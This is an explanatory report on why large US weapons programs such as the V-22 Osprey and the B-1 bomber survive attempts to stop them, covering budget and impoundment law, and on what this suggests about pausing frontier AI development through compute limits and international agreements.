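# Institutional momentum and the difficulty of pausing frontier AI development

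## What it means to stop a program, and who can do it

Institutional momentum is the tendency of a program to continue because people, contracts and organizations depend on it, whatever its current merits. The best-known example is the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an airplane. The US secretary of defense tried to end the program in 1989, but the aircraft still flies. Other large programs did stop, some after the government had spent billions on them. In 2026 there were calls to pause frontier AI development, meaning training and research aimed at AI systems more capable than the best that exist. Those calls raise the question of whether the forces that protected the Osprey would also protect AI.

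### Four different decisions

People use "stop" for at least four decisions. Suppose the Air Force plans to buy 100 aircraft at 20 a year. Cancelling the program means never buying another. Pausing it means buying none this year and intending to resume. Slowing it means buying 10 a year, so that the fleet takes ten years to build instead of five. Refusing to expand it means staying at 20 when the Air Force asks for 30.

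Cutting, pausing and cancelling a program each provoke a different amount of resistance. A contractor that loses half its yearly orders keeps its factory open, while cancellation closes it. A pause is harder to classify because the program is supposed to resume, but skilled workers take other jobs and small suppliers shut, so a long pause can end a program that nobody meant to end. Evidence about one decision therefore carries over poorly to another. A Congress that will not let a president cancel a bomber, for example, may still accept a smaller order.

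In AI, cancellation would mean a permanent ban on building more capable systems. A pause would halt that work for a time and leave existing systems in use. Slowing is called "pacing" in the 2026 debates, and refusing to expand could mean building no new data centers while the old ones keep training models. These options may differ less in practice than they do for aircraft. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) argues that slowing or steering development requires largely the same monitoring equipment and inspections as halting it, at least for a government that wants high assurance that companies and rival states comply.

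### How a weapons program gets its money

A US weapons program has to get through three stages every year. In the first, Pentagon officials choose which programs to fund. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on this planning process, this stage produces the Pentagon's part of the president's annual budget request and an updated five-year spending plan. The request is only a proposal, so leaving a program out of it shows Congress what the president wants but doesn't decide whether the program continues.

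The next step is authorization. Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than sixty years. The act sets defense policy and authorizes spending on programs ($883.7 billion for fiscal year 2025), but it doesn't provide the money. Even so, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on authorization calls the act a fairly reliable guide to what Congress will later fund.

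The money itself comes from an appropriation, a law by which Congress provides funds for a stated purpose, usually for one fiscal year (October 1 to September 30). Different committees write it, so a program's supporters can try to restore what the president left out through either the armed services committees or the appropriations committees, in both the House and the Senate.

Congress often misses the October deadline. It then passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that lets agencies keep spending at a set rate, such as the previous year's, for anywhere from a day to a full year. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on appropriations explains that without one, agencies may have to cease all work that the law does not exempt. So a program would halt if Congress did nothing, but when Congress cannot agree, last year's programs usually continue at roughly last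 year's level.

### When a president will not spend the money

A president who loses the argument in Congress can still try impoundment, which means delaying or withholding funds that Congress has provided. For most of US history, this caused little trouble. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2025) describes how Thomas Jefferson reported in 1803 that $50,000 for gunboats remained unspent because affairs on the Mississippi had turned peaceful. Conflict came when presidents used impoundment to overrule Congress. In 1949 Harry Truman withheld money for aircraft because Congress had funded 58 Air Force groups instead of the 48 his administration had requested. Richard Nixon went much further, freezing between $10 billion and $18 billion by the estimates of the time. Congress responded with the 1974 Act, which passed in its final form by 401 to 6 in the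 House and 75 to 0 in the Senate.

*Impoundment Control Act*, from the Government Accountability Office (the investigative arm of Congress), describes two kinds of impoundment that remain legal. A deferral delays spending, but not past the end of the fiscal year. A president may use it only to provide for contingencies, to gain savings from changed requirements or greater efficiency, or where another law specifically allows it. A rescission cancels the money. A president may propose one for policy reasons and withhold the funds for 45 days of continuous congressional session, but must release them if Congress has not passed a law agreeing to the cut by then.

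A president who dislikes a weapon may ask Congress to cancel it, but may not pause it for that reason once the 45 days are over. The Pentagon kept withholding the Osprey's funding after Congress had declined to cancel the aircraft, which the watchdog group CREW's *Key ICA Concepts* (2025) classes as an unauthorized deferral. Congress rarely approves requests to cancel funding. A rescission law that Donald Trump signed in July 2025 was the first to result from a president's request under the Act since 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025).

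The Trump administration has since tested a way around the limit, called a "pocket rescission". The president proposes a cancellation fewer than 45 days before the fiscal year ends, withholds the money while Congress considers the proposal, and lets the funding expire. In August 2025 the administration did this with $4.9 billion of foreign aid. A district judge ruled the maneuver illegal, but the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding the money, according to *Sharing the Facts About Last-Minute Funding Cuts*, a timeline by the advocacy group States United. The Court added that its order was not a final ruling on the merits.

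In September 2026 the administration tried again with $810 million for health, education and other programs. GAO called the move unlawful, while the White House argued that the 1974 Act does not expressly forbid it, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026). Several states and grant recipients sued. By October 2 one judge had suspended the deadline for cancelling $56 million in housing grants, according to Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026). If the courts accept the practice, a president could let a program's expiring money lapse each September without a vote, and congressional support would protect a program less than it protected the Osprey.

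### Who pays for frontier AI

Private companies fund frontier AI development from revenue, investment and borrowing. The work does not depend on annual appropriations, so Congress cannot end it by declining to fund it, and a president has no appropriated money to withhold. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use the term "Light-Touch" for an arrangement much like today's, in which private companies develop AI with limited government intervention. They doubt it can last because they expect governments to step in as AI gains economic and military importance.

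As long as the funding lasts, someone has to act for the work to stop. A company's leaders can halt their own projects without anyone's permission, which no Marine general could do with the Osprey. The government would need legal authority to halt every company at once, and a new law would have to pass the House, usually get 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and be signed by the president. Supporters of continued AI development therefore only have to keep a majority from forming, whereas the Osprey's supporters had to assemble one year after year. But the companies don't have the protection of the 1974 Act, and nothing obliges investors or lenders to keep paying if they lose confidence.

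### Seven mechanisms that could keep a program going

Seven explanations for why programs survive recur in the cases and in the debate over AI.

- Supplier spread is the distribution of a program's contracts and jobs over many states and congressional districts. It gives members of Congress a local reason to vote for a program whose value they may doubt. Critics call it "political engineering" when it is deliberate.
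- A congressional coalition is a group of members who back a program for differing reasons, such as jobs, strategy or a committee's standing. Together they can restore money that the president's request left out.
- A program champion is an organization inside government that wants the program and defends it, as the Marine Corps did the Osprey. It can supply Congress with expert arguments against the decision of its own superiors.
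- Sunk-cost framing is the argument that stopping would waste the money already spent. It can make finishing a bad project feel thriftier than abandoning it.
- Committed costs are sums not yet spent but owed under a contract, lease or loan even if work stops. They shrink the savings from stopping, sometimes to very little.
- Fear of a rival is the belief that a competing country or company will go ahead regardless. It can lead people to continue work that they would gladly halt if everyone else did.
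- The default outcome is what happens if no one with authority acts. Where the default is to carry on, delay and deadlock are enough to save a program.

Sunk and committed costs are easy to confuse, but only committed costs are a sound reason to continue. Suppose a project has spent $8 billion and needs $2 billion more, of which it already owes $1.5 billion under signed contracts. The $8 billion is gone either way, and cancelling saves only $500 million, so finishing makes sense if the completed project is worth more than that. Contract terms can change the answer. The Pentagon normally buys weapons under yearly contracts, but Congress permits a single contract covering two to five years for some programs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Multiyear Procurement (MYP) and Block Buy Contracting in Defense Acquisition* (2024) describes. A longer contract can lower the price by a few percent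 or more, but the government then owes more if it cancels partway through.

The mechanisms also reinforce one another. Defense and the National Interest's *Defense Power Games*, a web page critical of Pentagon buying, pairs political engineering with "front loading", the practice of understating a weapon's full cost to make the program easier to start. By the time the true cost is clear, the government has spent enough for suppliers, who are already in place, to make a sunk-cost argument for continuing.

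### Three kinds of AI pause

A company's leaders can decide on their own to pause its frontier AI development for weeks. They could stop training new models, keep selling access to finished ones, and restart whenever they chose. Competitors would carry on in the meantime, and the company would still have to pay for chips, buildings and staff.

A months-long pause under US law would bind every developer in the country, so they would not have to fear losing ground to domestic competitors, only to foreign ones. Lawmakers would have to define what must stop. One common proposal is a ceiling on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. Such a ceiling is easier to police than a limit on inference, which is running a finished model for its users. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips to train but only a few to run.

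Years of restraint would require an international agreement, because a state that slows down alone risks falling behind. In Barnett's version, governments would prohibit training above a compute threshold, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, track the production of new chips, and let other states verify all of these measures. People could keep using existing systems that were not catastrophically dangerous.

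Continued research makes a pause harder to maintain over time, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Published estimates of this reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A training run that takes 90,000 chips today would take about 10,000 in two years at the low end, and 25 at the high end. Barnett concludes that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need limits on AI research as well as on chips. Barnett and Scher think a worldwide halt might have to last decades. Both papers come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that favors such a halt, so they are more useful for judging what a long pause would require than how likely governments are to agree to one.

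### Why the programs that died matter

Large weapons programs tend to have suppliers in many states, so anyone who studied only the Osprey and other survivors would almost certainly conclude that spreading suppliers saves programs. According to Defense and the National Interest, no defense contractor can do without such tactics. If that is right, the canceled programs had widely spread suppliers too, and the trait cannot by itself explain why others survived. The other mechanisms on the list have the same problem, since any large project has sunk costs by the time someone tries to end it, and nearly all have a defender somewhere in government.

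The remedy for studying only programs that survived is to compare them with programs that ended, such as the F-22 fighter and the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas. One cancelled program with suppliers in most states is enough to show that spreading suppliers widely does not guarantee survival. But a handful of cases cannot show how much each mechanism matters, and these cases leave out programs so well protected that no leader ever tried to stop them. Momentum may be strongest in those programs.

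## The V-22 Osprey tiltrotor, 1989 to today

The Osprey first flew in March 1989, and five weeks later Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked Congress to end the program. Congress kept funding it, but Cheney withheld much of the money for three years, until the administration gave in shortly before the 1992 election. The program continued after two fatal crashes in 2000 and a review that could have ended it. In July 2026 the Marine Corps received the last Osprey it had planned to buy.

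### An aircraft the Army gave up

A tiltrotor has a large rotor on each wingtip. The rotors point upward for takeoff and landing, as on a helicopter, then tilt forward 90 degrees to act as propellers. The Marine version of the Osprey carries 24 troops at about 288 miles per hour, roughly twice the speed of the CH-46 helicopter it replaced. The Marines wanted it to fly troops far inland from ships beyond the horizon.

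The Marine Corps had been looking for a new transport since 1968 but did not want a tiltrotor at first. Navy Secretary John Lehman offered to back one after seeing a prototype at the 1981 Paris Air Show. *To Clip an Osprey's Wings* (Jensen, 1991) reports that the head of Marine aviation turned him down because he considered the technology too risky. Lehman persisted, and in December 1981 the Pentagon started a program for all four services with the Army in charge.

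The Army had planned to buy 231 Ospreys but soon withdrew. The Congressional Research Service's *V-22 Osprey Tilt-Rotor Aircraft Program* dates the withdrawal to 1982 and attributes it to affordability. Jensen dates the end of Army funding to fiscal 1985, so the exit may have been gradual. He suspects that the Army was protecting a $42 billion program for a new light helicopter. Both explanations could be true, since a service that cannot afford both aircraft will keep the one it cares about more. By 1989 the Marines accounted for 552 of the 657 Ospreys the Pentagon planned to buy.

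### Why Cheney tried to cancel it

Cheney took over the Pentagon in March 1989 with orders from President George H. W. Bush to cut spending. He had about five weeks to revise the Reagan administration's budget, which included the Osprey. He relied on David Chu, the head of the Pentagon's program analysis office. Chu had opposed the aircraft for years and failed to persuade three earlier secretaries to drop it.

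Their case was that cancelling the V-22 before production began would avoid most of its cost. At $42 million each, the price Jensen reports, the 657 planned aircraft would have cost about $28 billion. *V-22 Osprey Tilt-Rotor Aircraft* (Bolkcom, 2005) records that Cheney told the House Armed Services Committee he could not justify such spending on "a very narrow mission" that helicopters could perform. He proposed buying two existing types of helicopter instead.

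Cheney and Chu argued that a shrinking military had more urgent needs than the Osprey, so proof that it outflew a helicopter did not address their objection. They did not argue that it would fail, and a Pentagon memo from August 1990 acknowledged that the department had not openly opposed it on capability or reliability.

Tracy (1992), in *The V-22 Controversy*, suggests another motive, which he labels speculation. Cheney, a former congressman, may have picked a fight over the Osprey to draw attention away from strategic weapons he cared about more. The need for savings is a simpler explanation and fits his other cuts. By his own count, Cheney had ended more than 100 weapon systems by late 1991.

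### Four budgets, 1990 to 1993

The Pentagon left Osprey production out of four budgets in a row, and Congress provided money each time. The last column of the table shows the money the Pentagon then declined to spend.

| Fiscal year | Pentagon request | What Congress provided | What the Pentagon withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | No Osprey money; other helicopters instead | Up to $255 million for research; nothing new for production | $200 million left over from 1989 |
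| 1991 | No production money | $238 million for research; $165 million for test aircraft close to the production design | The $165 million, and still the $200 million from 1989 |
| 1992 | No new production money; permission to move the $165 million to research | Nearly $800 million | $790 million |
| 1993 | No Osprey money | Full funding | None reported |

For the 1990 budget, the House wanted to require new production spending, while the Senate wanted to freeze the production money left over from 1989. They compromised by funding research and waiting for an independent study before deciding on production. Meanwhile, they expected the Pentagon to spend the remaining $200 million from 1989 on parts, so that production could begin in 1991 if Congress chose.

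The Pentagon instead ordered the contractors to stop production work in December 1989, and two months later Bush formally deferred the $200 million. He argued that buying parts for an aircraft he meant to cancel would only add "unnecessary sunk costs". GAO (1990) ruled within a month that the deferral was unauthorized, because the president was substituting his own policy for Congress's decision.

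Congress wrote tighter instructions the next year. The Navy could spend the $165 million only on Ospreys for testing and related equipment, and could not spend the research money on a rival helicopter. The Pentagon replied that it was holding the $165 million only until Congress let it move the money to research. The White House budget office said this was not an impoundment because the money was technically available to spend. GAO (1991) rejected both arguments. It cited testimony from the Pentagon's comptroller, Sean O'Keefe, that Cheney had "no intention of proceeding with production".

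The $200 million stayed frozen for 14 months after GAO's first ruling. The Pentagon released it only in May 1991, after Congress passed an emergency spending law that ordered the department to commit the money within 60 days.

Congress then increased the Osprey's funding, directing nearly $800 million to it for 1992. Jensen puts this at almost $200 million more than the contractors had said they needed. GAO's *1992 Navy Budget* (1991) had found that Congress could do without a planned $625 million addition. GAO's rulings defended Congress's right to decide but did not endorse the aircraft.

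Cheney's staff moved to reopen the CH-46 production line, closed for 20 years. The Pentagon argued that it could not spend the 1992 money because Congress had attached conditions that the Osprey could not meet in time. This was its best argument, since the prototypes did have problems with weight, vibration and software. But Congress knew about those problems and wanted the new test aircraft partly to solve them. GAO's *Impoundment Control* (1992) concluded that doubts about meeting a deadline did not excuse the Pentagon from trying.

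In that June 1992 report, GAO treated the $790 million as a cancellation that the president had failed to report. This started a 45-day period under the 1974 Act, which ended on August 3. By August 19 the Pentagon had released all the money to the Navy, according to GAO (1992). Richard Aboulafia, an aviation analyst quoted in The Hill's *Marines, Weldon score victory on Osprey*, recalled that members of Congress also threatened to take legal action or cut funding for Cheney's own office. Cheney then offered to let work continue if the Osprey competed against a new helicopter.

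In the 1992 presidential campaign, Bill Clinton and Al Gore supported the Osprey, and the Bush administration opposed it until late October, when Vice President Dan Quayle announced a new contract. On October 22, twelve days before the election, the Navy awarded Bell and Boeing $550 million to build four Ospreys and modify two prototypes. The election probably explains the timing of the announcement better than it explains the outcome, because the Pentagon had released the withheld money two months earlier.

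Cheney failed to cancel the Osprey but did delay it. Almost three years passed between the order to stop production work and the new contract, and the Pentagon bought its first production aircraft only in fiscal 1997. In effect he paused production while research continued. Prototypes kept flying and Congress kept paying for development, so Bell and Boeing still had an Osprey program when the dispute ended.

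### The people who saved it

Curt Weldon, a Pennsylvania Republican whose district benefited from Boeing's plant near Philadelphia, led the campaign in the House. His allies included Jim Wright of Texas, the former House speaker, in whose district the aircraft was to be built. Weldon told The Hill that supporters bought 535 model Ospreys, enough for every member of Congress, and parked an early Osprey in front of the Capitol. He met every week with the labor unions and the companies. When Les Aspin, the Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, tried to keep Osprey funding out of a defense bill, he lost a close vote.

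The wider alliance called itself the Tilt Rotor Technology Coalition. The Los Angeles Times' *Cutbacks, Cancellation Possible for Osprey* lists contractors, auto workers' unions, technology enthusiasts and former Marines in Congress among its participants. Weldon's backers in the House ranged from liberals such as Ron Dellums and Barney Frank to the conservative Bob Dornan. The companies also recruited business leaders who had served in the Marines.

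Marine leaders had to be more careful, because Cheney was their superior. The commandant, General Alfred Gray, publicly supported the president's budget. But when members of Congress asked for his own opinion at hearings, he told them that the Osprey was the only acceptable replacement for the CH-46. His successor, Carl Mundy, also supported the aircraft.

The Marines had appealed to Congress against a president before. After the Second World War, Harry Truman's administration and the other services came close to abolishing the Corps, and Congress passed a law protecting it. Aboulafia adds that the Marines resisted any program that might compete with the Osprey. They would not ask for the helicopters Cheney was offering them.

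Jensen and Tracy were both Marine officers writing at the National War College, and Tracy interviewed mainly congressional staff and a Boeing representative, so they may overstate how much the Corps mattered and how unreasonable Cheney was. The Congressional Research Service also names Marine support as a key reason Congress kept the program, though it qualifies this with "reportedly".

### Thirty-five states or forty-seven

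Published counts of the states with Osprey work range from about 35 to 47. Jensen counted almost 40 in 1991, and Tracy counted 47 a year later. The Los Angeles Times reported 43 in 2001, and The Hill reported about 35 in 2005.

The counts were made at different times and measure different things. Tracy counted states with subcontractors, Jensen counted states that would have a stake in production, and the Los Angeles Times counted states where people already worked on the program. Contractors also had a reason to give Congress the highest number they could defend, and Tracy's paragraph on the subcontractors cites Boeing's congressional affairs manager. The lower figures are probably no less accurate for what they measure.

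Job estimates vary for similar reasons. Jensen's figure of 35,000 was for producing the much larger fleet planned in 1991, while the Los Angeles Times counted about 15,000 people at work a decade later.

The work was spread widely but thinly. Tracy mentions "dozens" of subcontractors in 47 states, which would leave many states with only one or two. The largest employers were in Texas and Pennsylvania. In 2005 Bell alone had about 3,000 people working on the Osprey in Fort Worth and Amarillo. Members of Congress from those two states had a strong reason to organize a campaign, while most others had at best a small reason to join one.

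### Which support could the program have lost?

The V-22 program could most easily have done without the hope of civilian use. Supporters expected tiltrotors to carry commuters between city centers, and a 1988 study by the Federal Aviation Administration and NASA concluded that they could relieve crowded airports. Weldon warned that Japan would build them if the United States did not. These arguments may have won over members of Congress with no local factory and little interest in weapons. But Bolkcom was still describing civilian tiltrotors as a future possibility in 2005, the year the Pentagon approved full production.

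The independent study helped the Osprey more. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center, reported in April 1990 that the Osprey was the most cost-effective option for every mission it had examined. Chu's office had written four months earlier that the study would not change Cheney's decision, and it did not. An aircraft can be the best value for its mission and still cost more than the Pentagon wants to spend on that mission. But according to Jensen, the study won the Osprey more supporters in Congress.

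However, Congress had refused to end the program in the fall of 1989, before it had any results from the study. The program would probably have survived an inconclusive report, but an unfavorable one would have been a far greater threat because Congress had agreed to use the study in deciding whether to start production. A 1994 Navy analysis also favored the Osprey but was less one-sided. It found that the aircraft would cost more than an equal number of helicopters and that its speed gave little advantage over short distances.

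Jobs explain why Texas and Pennsylvania fought so hard. They explain less about why other members chose the Osprey over helicopters that would also have created jobs somewhere. Weldon made this point himself when critics called the Osprey "pork", meaning spending that mainly serves a member's home district. Any replacement, he said, would be somebody else's pork. The jobs argument also has to account for the 100-odd systems that Cheney did end, whose contractors employed people too. Still, Aspin lost only narrowly, so the Osprey had few votes to spare. It probably needed its home-state organizers, though it is less clear that it needed suppliers in more than 40 states. (Statistical studies of whether contracts change votes come up with the F-22.)

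The Marines' support was the hardest to replace. They needed a new transport because the CH-46 was old and becoming less reliable, but Cheney had offered to meet that need with helicopters. The Corps rejected them, which left the Osprey as the only way to meet the need. If Gray had told Congress that helicopters would do, members would have been forcing an expensive aircraft on a service that did not want it. Tracy thinks that without the Marines the program would have looked like pork and probably died. The Army's departure is a partial test of that view. The program lost its original leader and 231 planned sales, but it continued because another service badly wanted the aircraft.

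Cheney's repeated withholding of funds also gave Congress its own reason to fight. A Senate staff member told Tracy that it had made the Osprey a "manhood issue", and Jensen writes that some members backed the aircraft only because Cheney refused to deal with them. This made the coalition larger and angrier, but it cannot explain why Congress rejected the cancellation in the first year, before Cheney had withheld any funds. The smallest coalition that could have saved the Osprey was therefore probably the Marines and a well-organized group from Texas and Pennsylvania. Hopes for civilian use and the favorable study strengthened the coalition, but it might have succeeded without them.

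### The crashes of 2000

An Osprey crashed near Tucson, Arizona, on April 8, 2000, killing all 19 people aboard. The pilot was descending faster than the recommended 800 feet per minute, and investigators suspected vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. Any helicopter can enter this state, but on a tiltrotor it may affect one rotor before the other. In November the Pentagon's chief weapons tester found the Osprey effective but too unreliable for service. On December 11, just before a decision on full production, a hydraulic line burst on another Osprey in North Carolina. A software fault then made the aircraft uncontrollable, and it crashed, killing all four Marines aboard.

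Within weeks, an anonymous letter claimed that the Osprey squadron's commander had told mechanics to lie in maintenance records until the production decision was safe, and he admitted falsifying them. The Los Angeles Times called cancellation a real possibility. Cheney was now vice president, and O'Keefe had returned to government as deputy budget director. Some members of Congress said privately that the deaths had made it hard to support the program in public.

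General James Jones, the Marine commandant, asked for an independent review and an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2001). But when a news outlet reported that the Marines were looking for an alternative, he said in a statement that the Corps was not developing a backup plan. The Marines had avoided competing programs for a decade, and ending the Osprey would have left them with old helicopters and years of work to find a successor.

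Defense Secretary William Cohen had set up a review panel under John Dailey, a retired Marine general. In April 2001 the panel reported that the Osprey was not ready for service, but found nothing inherently wrong with tiltrotors. It recommended cutting production to the "bare minimum" while engineers fixed the faults. Dailey's Marine background left the panel open to criticism, but a separate NASA-led review that November also found no aerodynamic reason to stop development.

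Congress required by law that production stay at the minimum rate until the secretary of defense could certify that the aircraft was safe, reliable and effective. Program officials thought the factories could sustain no fewer than about 12 a year, less than half the number once planned for 2002. Jones and the Pentagon's comptroller said openly that this rate would keep subcontractors in business during the repairs. From fiscal 2002 through 2005, the Pentagon bought more than 40 Ospreys, about 11 a year, while it was still testing whether the aircraft was fit for service. Nineteen finished Ospreys went into storage to await modification.

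Slowing production therefore protected the program, which a complete halt might not have done. But it also meant the government kept buying aircraft it knew it would have to fix.

The Osprey returned to the air in May 2002, after being grounded for 17 months, with rerouted hydraulic lines and a better warning system. The Navy also dropped some requirements, such as being able to land like a helicopter after losing engine power and protecting troops from chemical weapons. Critics said this lowered the standards. After a second round of trials in 2005, testers recommended it for service, and the Pentagon approved full production that September.

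The program survived its worst year partly because engineers could fix the immediate faults and the Marines had no other aircraft ready. Its supporters also had an easier political task than in 1989. They did not have to overturn a cancellation, because Donald Rumsfeld, the new defense secretary, asked Congress for 12 more Ospreys in June 2001.

### What the multiyear contract added

In March 2008 the Pentagon signed a $10.4 billion contract for 167 Ospreys over five years. It expected to save $427 million, or about 4 percent, compared with yearly contracts. Purchases rose from 16 aircraft in fiscal 2007 to 36 in 2009, then were 35 a year from 2010 through 2012.

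The multiyear contract made later cuts harder, but it doesn't explain why the Osprey survived, because the Pentagon signed it after the aircraft had entered service. The House Appropriations Committee acknowledged in 2011 that such contracts "reduce available budgetary flexibility", but judged them worthwhile for a weapon the Pentagon would almost certainly keep buying. Appropriators in both chambers urged the Pentagon to consider a second multiyear contract for the Osprey. By then the aircraft's supporters no longer had to defend its production every year, as they had under Cheney.

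Opponents could not end the program, but the fleet ended up smaller than the Marines had hoped. The planned total fell by nearly a third, from 657 aircraft in 1989 to 523 in 1994 and 458 in 1997, and the Marines' share dropped from 552 to 360.

### The fleet in 2026

The Marines accepted their 359th and final Osprey on July 28, 2026. They intend to fly the aircraft through 2055, according to Sampson's *US Marine Corps welcomes delivery of final MV-22B Osprey* (2026). Production continues for the other services, and the Congressional Research Service's *V-22 Osprey Aircraft* (2025) projects that the line will close in fiscal 2028. The report lists 469 US purchases and 17 aircraft for Japan. In 2019 the Pentagon estimated the program's total acquisition cost at $55.7 billion.

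By July 2025, Osprey accidents had killed 65 people, 35 of them after the aircraft entered service in 2007. In November 2023 a gearbox failed on an Air Force Osprey off Japan, and all eight people aboard died. The military grounded every Osprey for more than three months, then let them fly only within 30 minutes of a place to land. Navy and Air Force Ospreys were still under that limit in September 2025, when the program office aimed to return them to full operations in 2026.

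The Osprey's safety record varies by service and by measure. From fiscal 2015 to 2024, Marine Ospreys had 2.56 of the most serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, slightly below the average of 2.67 for all Marine aircraft. Air Force Ospreys had 11.55, against 1.65 for the whole Air Force, though rates are erratic for a fleet of about 50 aircraft. *Osprey Aircraft* (Moldafsky, 2026) reports that the Marine Osprey rate, when less costly accidents are included, rose from an average of 8.6 in 2015–2022 to 13.9 in 2023 and 2024.

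Two government reviews appeared in December 2025. The Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR (2025), reaffirmed that the Osprey was safe to fly under existing controls and made 32 recommendations. But its reviewers found that officials had often identified risks without working to resolve them, according to The Air Current. GAO found 28 unresolved risks specific to the Osprey, with a median age of about nine years. Moldafsky attributes the delays partly to difficult engineering and shifting funding priorities. The Marines do not expect to have improved gearboxes across their fleet until January 2033, according to Shephard's *USMC advances MV-22B Osprey safety and reliability upgrades*.

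Withdrawing the Osprey now would be much harder than cancelling it in 1989, when the Marines had only prototypes. The program office estimates that the Osprey provides about three quarters of the Corps' rotary-wing support. Lieutenant General William Swan, the head of Marine aviation, said at the final delivery that commanders "build operations around the assumption that the MV-22B will be there".

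## The B-1 bomber, the F-35's second engine and the Navy's F/A-XX fighter

Continued research helped the Osprey program survive Dick Cheney's attempts to cancel it, and research had a similar effect on two other US military aircraft. President Jimmy Carter cancelled production of the B-1 bomber in 1977 but let test flights continue, and Ronald Reagan revived it in 1981. In 2025 the Pentagon tried to pause the Navy's next fighter, the F/A-XX, while giving it enough money to finish design work, and 15 months later it hired Boeing to develop the aircraft. A second engine for the F-35 fighter fared worse. Congress funded it for four years against the wishes of two presidents, and its makers gave up within eight months of the funding ending.

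### Carter's decision on the B-1

The Air Force wanted the B-1 to replace its aging B-52s and reach Soviet targets by flying low, where radar was less likely to detect it. By the time Carter took office in January 1977, the Ford administration had approved the first production contracts. The Department of Defense's *Statement by the Secretary of Defense* announcing the contracts lists $1.53 billion for the B-1 in fiscal 1977. More than two thirds of that was for factory tooling, the first three production bombers and materials for eight more.

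Carter had called the B-1 "wasteful of taxpayers' dollars" during the primaries, according to The Harvard Crimson. On June 30, 1977, he announced he was cancelling production. The Federation of American Scientists says a principal reason was the estimated price, which had grown from $30 million to $100 million per aircraft. The planned fleet of 244 would have cost about $24 billion, according to *From Cancelled to Combat*, an article by MiGFlug, a company that sells rides in fighter jets.

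Carter also had another way to perform the mission. A B-52 could launch a cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft with a nuclear warhead, without entering Soviet airspace. The missile was cheaper than a bomber and harder for radar to detect. The Air Force had hired Boeing in 1974 to develop one, so Carter could speed up an existing project. Time's *Carter's Big Decision* reported that he brought the schedule forward by three years, and that modifying each B-52 would cost about $700,000, not counting the missiles.

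He may have had another alternative in mind that he could not discuss publicly. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, attributes the cancellation partly to his expectation that the Air Force would develop a stealth bomber, which would be hard to detect on radar.

Cheney offered a substitute for the Osprey too, but Congress rejected it. Carter faced weaker opposition. According to the Weapons and Warfare account, antimilitary feeling was strong in Congress after the Vietnam War, and neither politicians nor officers firmly agreed that the country needed a new bomber to fly into defended airspace. The B-1 was also over budget and behind schedule.

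### What survived between 1977 and 1981

Carter stopped production but not testing. B-1 prototypes kept flying until 1981, by which time they had logged nearly 1,900 hours, according to MiGFlug. Time reported in 1977 that the flights would mainly improve equipment for jamming enemy radar, which could help engineers design any future bomber. They would also leave Carter free to change his mind if new technology or world events made the B-1 more attractive. Rockwell, the manufacturer, argued that the data was valuable whatever happened to production. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Tale of Two Bombers* describes the continued flights as "insurance".

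The testing preserved the test aircraft, the design and a team that knew how to fly and improve the bomber, but it did not preserve the production effort. Time predicted that the Pentagon would scrap the three production bombers then under construction, and after Reagan revived the program, the Air Force waited about four years for its first new aircraft.

Political support for the bomber grew after the cancellation. Conservatives were outraged that Carter had given it up when the Soviet Union had about 700 long-range bombers and 1,500 intercontinental missiles. Reagan made the decision an issue in his 1980 campaign, calling it evidence of weakness. By 1981 both the House and the Senate were pushing for some kind of new bomber, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New design touches, $200 million price tag, and all*. Reagan, as president, used the B-1 option that Carter had kept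 open for himself.

### What the revival cost

Reagan announced the B-1's revival on October 2, 1981. The Christian Science Monitor's *US lays out $2.2 billion to get B-1 bomber going* reported that Congress authorized $20.5 billion for 100 bombers. Carter had turned down 244 aircraft at about $24 billion, so the price of each bomber had doubled to about $200 million.

The four-year gap caused only part of that increase. US consumer prices rose by about half between 1977 and 1981, which alone would have raised the price of a $100 million bomber to about $150 million. The new version also had different wings and electronics, and the order was smaller, so each aircraft carried a larger share of fixed costs such as tooling. The totals do not show how much of the remaining increase came from stopping and restarting production.

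Preserving the B-1 design saved time. In 1981 the Air Force planned to have 15 B-1s in service by 1986 and all 100 by 1988, while the stealth bomber was still being designed and would not arrive until the 1990s. That head start gave Reagan a reason to buy the older design even though a better one was coming. But the purchase also committed the government to two new bombers at once, at an estimated combined cost of $50 billion to $60 billion.

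The test flights could not have revived the B-1 without Reagan's election, but they gave him an aircraft that had already flown for years, so he could promise bombers within five years of taking office.

### A second engine for the F-35

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the Pentagon developed for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. In 1996, early in the jet's development, Congress told the Pentagon to make sure engine makers would compete to power it. Pratt & Whitney makes the main engine, the F135, and General Electric and Rolls-Royce developed the alternative, the F136.

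For a decade, presidents routinely asked Congress to fund the F136, the F-35's second engine. That changed with the fiscal 2007 budget, according to Gertler (2011), *F-35 Alternate Engine Program*, a report for the Congressional Research Service. George W. Bush proposed ending the program that year and in the next two budgets, and Barack Obama did the same for fiscal 2010, but Congress refused all four times.

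Congress had provided about $2.5 billion through fiscal 2009, according to an earlier edition of the report (Gertler, 2010). It added $430 million for research and $35 million for procurement for fiscal 2010 (Congressional Research Service, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program*, 2010).

According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of the second engine argued that competition between engine makers had saved money on the F-15 and F-16 fighters and made their engines more reliable. They said a second engine would also reduce the risk of one fault grounding every F-35, which mattered because three services would depend on the aircraft. They also warned that ending the program could harm relations with the allies involved in it.

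Opponents replied that most military aircraft have a single engine supplier. They thought the Pentagon would get a better long-term price by signing multiyear contracts with one company, and would avoid having to maintain two kinds of engine in the field.

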